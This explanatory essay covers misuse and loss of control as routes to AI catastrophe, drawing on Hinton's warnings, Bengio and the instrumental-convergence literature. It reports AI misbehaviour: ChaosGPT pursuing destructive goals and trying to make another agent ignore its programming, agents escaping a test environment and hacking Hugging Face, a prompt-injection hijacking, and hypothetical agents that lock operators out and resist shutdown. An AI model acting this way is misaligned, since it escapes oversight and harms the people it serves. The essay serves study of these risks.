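# Misuse and Loss of Control as Pathways to AI Catastrophe

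## What do misuse and loss of control mean?

Misuse and loss of control are two of the dangers that researchers and governments associate with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, while loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Policy usually handles them separately. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses malicious use and loss of control in separate sections of its chapter on risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control separately among the four systemic risks that companies have to assess. But the two can also occur together. In a scenario that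 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton sketched in 2023, a bad actor lets machines create their own sub-goals, and one of these is to gain power.

### Agents, goals and sub-goals

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents.

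Most current agents have a large language model at their core, the kind of text-producing program that powers chatbots. Other software gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such agents using a typical loop. The model reads a description of the situation, writes out some reasoning and picks a tool. The software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model, which starts the next round. The loop ends when the model marks the task as complete or reaches a limit on tool calls.

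An AI agent might manage a hospital's computer networks. It reads logs, installs updates, opens and closes accounts, and blocks suspicious traffic, often when nobody is watching. The company that trained the model is the developer. The hospital's network team is the operator, meaning whoever gives an AI system its goal or instructions in a particular use. Often the developer also hosts the model on its own servers, and then each party sees only part of what happens. The developer can read the model's inputs and outputs but cannot see what the agent does on the hospital's machines.

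*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. People often leave their goals vague or never put them into words. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that serves a larger one. If the team asks the agent to keep a network up all winter, the agent can work out without being told that it will need administrator passwords and early warning of attacks. Most of an agent's usefulness comes from working out sub-goals, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent on a long task may derive intermediate goals that its operator never specified or foresaw.

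In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) think that even current AI systems have goals in some sense. They suggest that readers who doubt this can stipulate that the AI at issue is an autonomous system whose behaviour is directed at some end. The risk arguments depend on nothing more than that, and in particular they don't depend on the AI being conscious.

### Aligned with whom?

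An AI system is aligned with a person or group if it pursues what that person or group intends it to pursue. Writers often drop the "with" and speak of "aligned AI", which wrongly suggests that an aligned system has good character. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung separate the technical question of how to align an AI with given goals from the ethical question of which goals those should be. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned in the technical sense.

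The parties can also want different things. Suppose the head of the hospital's network team orders the agent to delete a month of access logs on the night before an audit. An agent aligned with him would delete them, but one aligned with its developer, which trained it not to destroy evidence, would refuse. To him, the refusal would look like a malfunction. Uuk and colleagues argue more generally that alignment with the developer can reduce users' control.

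An AI system can also be under control without being aligned. The hospital may keep control of an agent whose aims are badly off if a human has to approve every command the agent issues. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control, since strong enough safety measures might contain an unaligned system. They caution that researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough to contain a highly capable one.

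### How large is a catastrophe?

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population (about 800 million people today) over a wide area but leaves recovery possible. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover, as with extinction or a permanent tyranny. Their historical examples of catastrophe are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Influenza killed well under a tenth of the people then alive, so "affects" has to include the sick and the bereaved as well as the dead.

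The line is rough, and other authors draw it more loosely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, uses "severe harm" to mean incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. A ransom attack on one hospital is not a catastrophe by either standard, though it is a crime and may be a tragedy. The hospital example is here only to show the mechanics. To be catastrophic, the same events would have to occur across the networks of whole countries.

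### Two causes and an outcome

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. Chocron and colleagues describe, for instance, how a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the user act against the developer's intent. That is reasonable for a company planning its own defences, but it excludes developers who deliberately use their own AI to cause harm, and a full account of catastrophe has to include them.

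A malicious person can use someone else's agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which someone hid instructions in a website. Google's Antigravity agent read the page and then stole its own user's passwords and code. The user meant no harm, but the attacker was giving the instructions during the hijacking and so was in effect the operator.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and operators did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing agent that learned the wrong end. Researchers trained it to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that spot rather than collect the coin, and both goals produced the same behavior during training. Chocron and colleagues illustrate wrong means with a hypothetical agent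 told to stop customers from cancelling their subscriptions. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment.

Other examples are more serious. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed evaluation environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that misaligned agents have also tried to hack government websites. Plain errors are a separate category. If an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no way of knowing that the line needed maintenance, Shah and colleagues call that a mistake, and the remedy is ordinary safety engineering.

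Unlike these two, loss of control is an outcome, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever the cause. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on whether recovery must be impossible. It therefore proposes a scale. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and the example given is human extinction.

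It also matters who has lost control. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. If a thief copies the model behind the hospital's agent, the developer has lost control of that copy and the thief has gained it. That is a serious security failure, but somebody still controls the copy. Fears of catastrophe from loss of control concern the stronger case, in which nobody controls the model.

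Lists of AI risks often put misuse and loss of control side by side, as xAI's safety policy does with its two major categories. The two can overlap, because misuse is a cause and loss of control is an outcome. Misuse can lead to loss of control, but so can an accident, much as either arson or a faulty plug can start a fire that destroys a house.

An AI catastrophe could happen the same way. Suppose an extortion gang gets hold of the network agent and orders it to copy itself onto every machine it can reach and to resist removal, and the agent complies. Some weeks later the police arrest the gang, but the copies keep running because nobody ever built a way to recall them. The chain of events began with misuse and ended in loss of control, even though the AI did only what its operator ordered.

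Bengio and colleagues write that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designs or instructs it to. Researchers have spent more effort on cases where the AI does so without instructions, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Loss of control could also be "passive", with no malicious person or AI working against human control, if people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer oversee them in practice.

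The causes can also contribute to each other. Grey and Segerie note that a malicious person who corrupts an AI's training may produce a misaligned AI. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. Misalignment often doesn't lead to loss of control, because someone notices and switches the system off.

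### Four combinations of operator and AI

Most cases can be classified by whether the operator intends harm and whether the AI obeys the operator. The network agent can fit any of the four combinations.

| | The AI follows the operator | The AI does not follow the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator means well** | *Ordinary use.* The hospital's team asks for security updates, and the agent installs them. | *Misalignment.* The team asks for a network that never goes down, and the agent locks the team out so that nobody can switch it off. |
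| **The operator means harm** | *Misuse.* A gang orders the agent to encrypt one hospital's files for ransom, and the agent does so. | *Misuse and misalignment together.* The gang gives the same order, but the agent spreads to other hospitals and locks the gang out too. |

The familiar contrast between bad people and bad machines covers misuse (bottom left) and misalignment (top right), but leaves out the case where a malicious operator has a disobedient AI (bottom right).

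An attempt at misuse can cause harm even when the operator's plan fails. It is understandable to overlook this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that an operator who can't steer an AI can't carry out a plan with it, so deliberate catastrophic misuse seems to require an AI that is at least fairly well aligned with the person misusing it. That is hard to dispute when the harm depends on the plan succeeding, but it doesn't always. The gang in the table wanted one ransom payment, and for that it had to be able to unlock the files afterwards. Once the agent has escaped the gang's control, the hospitals have nobody to pay and the police can't stop the agent by arresting anyone.

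Definitions can also obscure this case. Chen and colleagues count every harmful action in a malicious scenario as misuse and reserve "misalignment" for benign scenarios, so they would classify the runaway agent's actions as misuse and leave its disobedience uncounted.

The same cell also includes a harmless case. An agent that receives malicious orders will often refuse them because of its alignment training, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, although the user can then try to jailbreak it by wording requests to get past its safeguards. The agent that refuses and the agent that runs away both disobey the gang, but the one that refuses still follows its developer, while the one that runs away follows no one. We therefore learn little from an AI's disobedience unless we also know whom, if anyone, it obeys instead.

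The distinction between bad operators and disobedient AI matters in practice because it determines what developers watch, what they test and which safeguards they build. This is why Shah and colleagues sort risks by who has the bad intent. Against misuse, a developer watches its users, tests whether the model could give them dangerous abilities, and restricts who gets access. Against misalignment, it watches the model, tests whether the model does what its makers intended, and limits what it can do, much as a bank would with an employee it didn't fully trust. A login check on the network agent might well keep out the gang, but it wouldn't help the hospital team that has the right password and is locked out anyway.

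## What did Geoffrey Hinton warn of in 2023?

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, aged 75, announced that he was leaving Google and began to warn the public about two dangers: malicious people using AI, and AI taking control away from people. He moved back and forth between them as he spoke to four news outlets and a technology conference within five days. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who took up neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a graduate student in 1972. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for this work, and the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024.

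### The interviews of May 2023

The New York Times (2023) published the first interview on 1 May. Hinton said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things, a line that news stories about him were still repeating in 2026. Some of his other worries had little to do with bad actors. He thought AI might take over a good deal of office work. In the longer term, he feared for humanity because AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from their training data, and people were starting to let the systems run their own code.

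The next day an interviewer asked him to say more about the bad actors. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which a leader like Vladimir Putin let robots set sub-goals for themselves. In time, the robots might settle on one like "I need to get more power". Hinton had been asked about misuse, but his scenario led to robots seeking power without being ordered to.

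Hinton explained in *MIT Technology Review* why anyone would let robots choose their own methods. According to Nguyen, in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'*, he said that Putin wouldn't hesitate to make hyper-intelligent robots for killing Ukrainians, and that a commander who wanted such robots to fight well would not "micromanage" them.

Hinton spoke at a conference on 3 May, this time without naming a dictator. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes him as worrying that "sooner or later someone will wire into them" the ability to create sub-goals. He added that some versions of ChatGPT could already do it. So software companies had begun to make the decision he had imagined Putin making, but for ordinary commercial reasons. The ability to create sub-goals is now a defining feature of AI agents.

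Two days later, in a PBS television interview that Bennett and Cuevas published, Hinton briefly mentioned fake news, polarisation and unemployment. He then said he wanted to talk about a different risk, that of superintelligent AI (AI much smarter than people) taking control.

### Which steps need malice?

In Hinton's nightmare scenario, a malicious actor gives a machine a harmful goal and lets it form its own sub-goals, because that makes it more effective. The machine works out that gaining power would help, and eventually the actor may lose control of it too. The answer the BBC printed ends at the sub-goal of getting power. Hinton addressed the loss of control at the conference, where he said that if we let AI take over, "it will be bad for all of us".

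On PBS, Hinton made the same argument without assuming a malicious user. He said that someone who wants to get to the airport creates a sub-goal of finding a taxi. He argued that an AI able to create sub-goals will find quite quickly that getting more control makes all its other goals easier to achieve. We might therefore give an AI "a perfectly reasonable goal" and find that it pursues a lot more power to achieve it. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general thesis that very different final goals favour the same sub-goals. When the interviewer asked whether this would require sentience, Hinton declined to bring sentience into the argument.

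The hospital's network agent can go through the same steps as Putin's robots:

| Step | With a malicious operator | With a well-meaning operator |
|---|---|---|
| The operator sets a goal | Putin orders robots to kill Ukrainians. | The hospital asks an agent to keep its network running. |
| The operator lets the AI form sub-goals | Robots fight better if nobody has to approve each move. | The agent fixes faults faster if nobody has to approve each command. |
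| The AI finds that power helps | Control of more weapons and factories would help the robots win. | Control of every password would help the agent prevent faults. |
| The operator loses control | The robots ignore an order to stand down. | The agent locks the team out so that nobody can switch it off. |

Only the top row, setting the goal, requires a malicious person. The rows below it, if they follow at all, follow from wanting the AI to be effective. The last row also requires an AI that can get and keep power. Hinton thought a superintelligent AI could do this because it would be very good at manipulating people. He compared us to a two-year-old whose parent asks whether he wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise he could refuse both. This argument is about the AI's ability, so it applies equally whoever the operator is.

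Malice still makes the scenario worse. Putin's robots do terrible harm even while they are obedient and under control, but the hospital's agent does not. A malicious developer also has a reason to leave out the best safeguard, which is to make kindness to people a machine's first rule. Hinton pointed out on PBS that a defence department may not want that rule, since some would rather have machines that kill a particular group. If such a machine then seeks power, nobody has trained it to spare the people in its way. Asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, Hinton said it was "the combination."

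Putin is a somewhat odd example, though. A dictator who wants to win a war also wants to be in charge afterwards, so he has more reason than most people to keep his robots under tight control. In Hinton's scenario, he would have to give up some of that control to make them more effective. That is plausible if he fears losing the war or is in an arms race, but less plausible if he feels secure, and Hinton didn't discuss the difference.

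### An agent told to destroy humanity

A month before these interviews, someone had given an AI agent an openly malicious goal. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that breaks a user's goal into smaller tasks and has a language model work through them. According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, read and save files, execute code and talk to other AI agents. The user had also given it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI".

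The Quint lists the five goals in the user's video of 5 April 2023: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user then switched on "continuous mode", after a warning that the program could run forever or do things he would not usually authorise.

ChaosGPT then mostly searched the web. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent reasoned that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It searched Google, learned about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers interested in such weapons. It recruited a second agent to do more research. When the second agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming.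 That didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. By the time Vice reported on it, its only outside effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* says ChaosGPT failed because it lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Agents at that time were bad at long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. The second agent's refusal was a small additional obstacle, and it came from the kind of safety training that a determined attacker would try to remove.

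ChaosGPT shows that if anyone can give an agent orders, someone will eventually order it to destroy humanity, even if only to make a video. Nobody knows whether this user meant it. ChaosGPT is poor evidence that agents seek power on their own, because the user asked for global dominance and specified a power-hungry character. The agent didn't need to discover that power is useful. It came up with the idea of deceiving the second agent itself, but it also had instructions to be manipulative. ChaosGPT failed because it lacked the ability to succeed, so its failure is little evidence of what a more capable agent would do with the same five goals.

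### Bengio and the genocidal few

Yoshua Bengio's May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* considers what would happen if the agent were capable. Bengio shared the Turing Award with Hinton and later led the *International AI Safety Report*. Hinton commented on a draft of the essay, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argues that brains are biological machines, so it should be possible to build a machine that learns as well as a person does. Such a machine would overtake us because it could copy itself onto many computers, pool what the copies learned, and read the whole internet. It would be potentially rogue if it also pursued goals that did not reliably include the well-being of humanity. People could therefore build a rogue AI as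 soon as they knew the principles for building superintelligence.

In Bengio's view, the possibility of a rogue AI would become reality fastest if someone built one on purpose. A few people in any society would kill on an enormous scale out of hatred, delusion or religious conviction, but they are rare and generally lack the means. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, and then one or a few genocidal people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, take huge capital and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or a region. Bengio thought the obstacles to AI misuse were already weakening. Users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, computing was getting cheaper, and anyone could write new instructions for an open-source model. He added that no AI was yet powerful enough to carry out a genocidal order.

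"Rogue" is a confusing word for an AI that kills everyone because a user told it to. Such an AI is well aligned with its user and hasn't gone rogue in the usual sense, so this is a case of misuse. The goal is catastrophic from the start, so the danger doesn't depend on the AI discovering that power is useful. A dictator building an AI might be restrained by his wish to stay in charge, but someone who wants humanity dead has no reason to include an off switch.

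For the same reason, solving alignment would not remove the danger. Bengio writes that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it is not clear how to prevent other people from building the unsafe kind. Whether his few genocidal people are a serious threat depends largely on what the method costs. If it takes a data centre worth billions, a lone killer can't use it, and the concern is limited to governments, large companies and thieves. If many people can afford the hardware, the argument is hard to refute, unless defenders with their own AI can stop him.

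Bengio's essay then discusses unintended rogue AIs, which he considers a broader and less well understood set of cases. In one example, similar to Hinton's robots, a military AI ordered to destroy the enemy's computer infrastructure might come to treat the enemy's people as obstacles and act against them in ways its commanders never intended. In another, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that decimates the human population because the instructions did not define harm clearly enough.

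### What changed after 2023

By 2025 Hinton was keeping the two dangers apart. In a podcast interview that June, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he began by distinguishing "two completely different kinds of risk". One comes from people misusing AI, and "that's most of the risks and all of the short term risks". The other comes from AI that gets very smart and decides it doesn't need us. He said that he talks mainly about the second because so many people ask whether it is real. (His gut estimate of the chance that AI wipes us out was 10 to 20 per cent.)

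Hinton's long list of misuse risks included some that aren't misuse in the strict sense. Cyberattacks and viruses designed by "one crazy guy with a grudge" are misuse, but he also included social media feeds that drive people into hostile camps. Companies profit from showing people whatever makes them indignant, so the feeds can have this effect without anyone at the companies wanting it. This is a structural risk, meaning harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many parties rather than from anyone's intent. Hinton said misuse accounts for "most of the risks", but its share would be smaller if he had counted only deliberate harm.

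In 2023, Hinton warned that robot soldiers would be dangerous because they would form sub-goals of their own. In a later interview he listed them as a risk again, but for a different reason. When the interviewer suggested that the risk was malfunction, Hinton replied that the robots would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their builders wanted. Big countries would invade small ones more often, he said, because voters at home protest less over broken robots than over dead soldiers.

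Hinton accepted that the risks can combine. His example was a superintelligent AI that wants to get rid of people and makes a virus to do it. The weapon is on his list of misuse risks, but the example involves no malicious person. He made the same distinction to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, saying that people misusing AI is "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". In 2023 he had used "bad actor" to mean Putin, and he now applied it to AI as well. He also told her that solving one problem doesn't solve the others.

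In December 2025, Zhao asked Hinton what he had most wanted to tell the world when he left Google (Zhao 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Hinton replied that he had wanted to warn about superintelligent AI taking control. He said misuse was more urgent, but people understood it better. This mostly matches what he said in 2023. It fits the PBS interview and the conference talk very well, but the first two interviews less well, since his widely quoted remark was about bad actors and he described the nightmare scenario in answer to a question about them.

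Fortune (2026) describes a different shift in Hinton's warnings, from bad actors and loss of control in 2023 to mass unemployment and the capitalist system by 2025. This was mainly a change of emphasis. Hinton did come to say more about economics, but he was already worried about jobs in May 2023, when he told PBS that the gains from AI might help only the rich.

The bigger change was new evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic disclosed similar escapes by its own models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by finding existing solutions. The testers meant no harm, but the models took access that nobody had given them because it would help with the task. This is a small-scale example of the airport argument. The incident is weaker evidence about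 products in normal use, since OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test.

Hinton called the incidents "somewhat scary" at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August. *Godfather of AI* (Egan) quotes his prediction that as AIs get smarter we will see "more and more ability to escape control". He also expected plenty of "nasty cyberattacks" and said that an attacker has to succeed only once. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he also mentioned a new kind of computer worm from research at the University of Toronto. Unlike an ordinary worm, which looks for the same security flaw everywhere, this one uses language models to find new flaws as it spreads. A criminal could release such a worm on purpose and then be unable to recall it.

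Two other well-known researchers on the same stage were unimpressed by talk of a takeover. Andrew Ng, who once ran the research group Google Brain, objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species". He accused leading AI companies of spreading fear so that governments would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford asked for "science, not science fiction". Ng may be right about the companies' motives, but Hinton pointed out that companies investing in AI also have an interest in telling people that it won't go rogue. Neither motive is evidence of whether it will. Ng and Li both acknowledged the cybersecurity risks, so their disagreement with Hinton was about how far one can extrapolate from the July escapes, rather than about the escapes themselves.

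Hinton's central argument has hardly changed. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", which is the same reasoning as his airport argument but with a worse outcome. In 2023 he told PBS that it was as if aliens had landed and we hadn't taken it in because they speak good English. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that in October 2026 he was still talking about aliens and had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

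In 2023 Hinton thought companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. By August 2026 he no longer believed people could keep control of smarter machines by outthinking them, and he wanted developers to build AI that cares about people more than about itself, as a mother cares for a baby. Nobody knows how to do that reliably, and Hinton says only that we might manage it. This approach would also have to appeal to everyone who builds powerful AI, including the defence departments that he had described on PBS as wanting machines that kill.

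## Why might an AI agent seek power that nobody told it to seek?

Hinton argued on PBS that an AI with a reasonable goal might seek power to achieve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this argument about fifteen years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he disputed the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. His argument grew into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is still the most common reason for expecting a misaligned AI to try to take control.

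### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), described a robot that cares only about playing chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. Extra computers would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. He expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the self-protection step to his friends, but that adults at his lectures had angrily disputed it.

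The argument assumes only that the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, that it foresees how those actions will affect its own future, and that nothing in its goal or design counts against the unwelcome means. The robot doesn't have to hate anyone or fear death. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he was predicting what happens if designers do nothing about them.

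The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain sub-goals, because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He named five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. All five would help the hospital's network agent. If someone deletes the agent, it can't repair the network, and if someone rewrites its goal, it won't try to. It would also do the job better with sharper reasoning, better tools and more computers.

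Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent AI to be kind. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might treat people as a threat to the calculation and as raw material for it.

Popular versions of the thesis tend to drop his qualifications. Gathering resources may not be worth the trouble for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally strong rivals. And a software agent with no special attachment to its own survival needs to survive mainly to ensure that something keeps pursuing its goal. If a successor will pursue that goal equally well, the agent loses little from being switched off.

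### Counting goals

The phrase "a wide range of goals" is vague, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the claim precise enough to prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed, vary the reward function and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

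Suppose the network agent receives a shutdown notice. If it complies, it is switched off permanently. If it ignores the notice, it can choose to guard the network, sort the archive or calculate digits of pi, and it will do that task forever. The agent cares only about which of these four outcomes it ends up in. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a three in four chance that ignoring the notice is best for its goal, even though survival is not part of any of those three goals.

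The argument doesn't require knowing how likely each goal is. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of these, the highest reward falls on being off, and in the other 18 it falls on something the agent can only do while running. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each rearrangement of the rewards counts as one ballot. When they prove that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that it gets at least as many votes as the alternative, whatever rewards one starts with.

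They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets no matter what it does next. E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit.

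If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can still choose among three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. So ignoring the notice gives the agent more power, and it is also the best choice for most goals.

The same reasoning extends to much larger worlds. Roughly, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, plus some extra ones, the action with more options is better under most reward functions. The result is most general for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, permanent shutdown is a single state they can never leave, and under most reward functions it is better to end up somewhere else. In Pac-Man, avoiding immediate death is optimal under most reward functions, even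 though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The proof has limits, most of which Turner and colleagues point out. It covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes, and real systems are rarely optimal. The tendency also depends on patience, since an agent that cares only about its very next state is as likely to prefer the shutdown as not. "Power" can also be benign. A household robot keeps more of it by not breaking a vase, because a broken vase closes off options. Turner and colleagues don't yet know when an agent's power comes at other people's expense.

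More importantly, designers don't choose goals at random. If the hospital manages to train an agent that most prefers to be off whenever the team asks, its goal belongs to the remaining quarter. The theorem shows that safe goals are a minority, but not how reliably developers can train an agent to have one. Turner and colleagues suspect that this may be hard.

### What does a malicious operator change?

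A malicious operator chooses which outcome the agent most prefers, but malice by itself hardly affects the argument. If a gang replaces "guard the network" with "encrypt the hospital's files", three of the four outcomes still require the agent to be running, as before.

Two other things do affect it. One is whether the goal is ever finished. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast a closed-ended goal such as "have fun tonight" with an open-ended one such as "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. The other is whether anything restricts the agent's methods. An operator can change each of these separately:

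| What the operator changes | The order | What happens to power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the network up tonight, and ask before taking new access. | The agent has little use for extra power, and has to ask for it. |
| The goal becomes malicious | Encrypt this hospital's files tonight, and ask before taking new access. | The agent does harm, but still has little use for power beyond the job. |
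| The goal becomes open-ended | Keep the network up for as long as possible, and ask before taking new access. | Every extra password and backup helps a little, but the agent has to ask. |
| The limits go | Keep the network up tonight by any means, and never ask. | The agent has little use for extra power, but can take whatever it does want. |

The user of ChaosGPT changed all three at once, so even if the agent had been capable, we would have learned little about which change mattered most.

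Even a closed-ended goal may not keep an AI from using more and more resources. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count, and keep rechecking as long as doing so had no downside for it. It would stop sooner if its operator gave it a reason to prefer stopping.

Malice still matters indirectly. A malicious operator can ask an agent to seek power, as ChaosGPT's user did. People also try harder to stop an agent that is hurting them, so it would benefit more often from hiding and resisting shutdown. Finally, Omohundro's drives appear only where nobody counteracts them, and a gang has less reason than a hospital to spend money on doing so.

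But the gang would face the same problem as the hospital, because an agent that protects its goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that has to guard against an arsonist who wants to make it burn books. Once the arsonist succeeds, the agent wants to burn books and has just as much reason to resist him if he changes his mind.

### Is extreme power worth the trouble?

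In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin accepts that resources are useful but asks whether extreme amounts are. Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts would "promote" almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what alternative this has to be better than. The alternative can't simply be doing nothing, because doing nothing can promote a goal too, and it can't be better than itself. For example, a job applicant might get the post only if he does nothing.

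Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Seizing the world's resources may promote a goal compared with having none, but he argues that it generally doesn't compared with acquiring a moderate amount. The network agent gains a lot from a backup generator but would gain little more from controlling the national grid.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that companies have strong incentives to build AI with open-ended goals, and that for many such goals extreme power is more useful than moderate power. They add that taking over would require little effort from an AI far superior to people. An AI that could do many things at once also wouldn't have to choose between seeking power and working on its goal directly. Similarly, drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they look after their health in other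 ways too.

Sharadin's objection is convincing for goals with a natural end, but much less so for open-ended goals. Even where it succeeds, it rules out only extreme power-seeking. The agent that locks out the hospital's network team needs only a moderate amount of power, a few passwords, and many such agents could together do a great deal of damage.

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop advanced technology. Gallow also rejects the reply that a superintelligent AI could gain power with few drawbacks. A drawback is something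 the agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the AI's goals.

He then imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and proves that, in any one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one. The three-in-four result concerns a different kind of choice, in which the agent can pick its outcome later. Suppose instead that after the network agent ignores the shutdown notice, chance decides which of the three outcomes it gets. Its favourite is still among them three times in four, but the agent can't choose it. It has to compare being off with the average of the other three, and with random goals it is equally likely to prefer either. So random goals favour staying on because the agent can choose later, not because staying on has more possible outcomes.

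Gallow agrees that agents have some bias towards acts that leave them more choices later, and towards keeping their desires unchanged. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which can discourage seeking power, since the results of gaining power are often hard to predict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that Gallow discussed online, he admitted he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given case.

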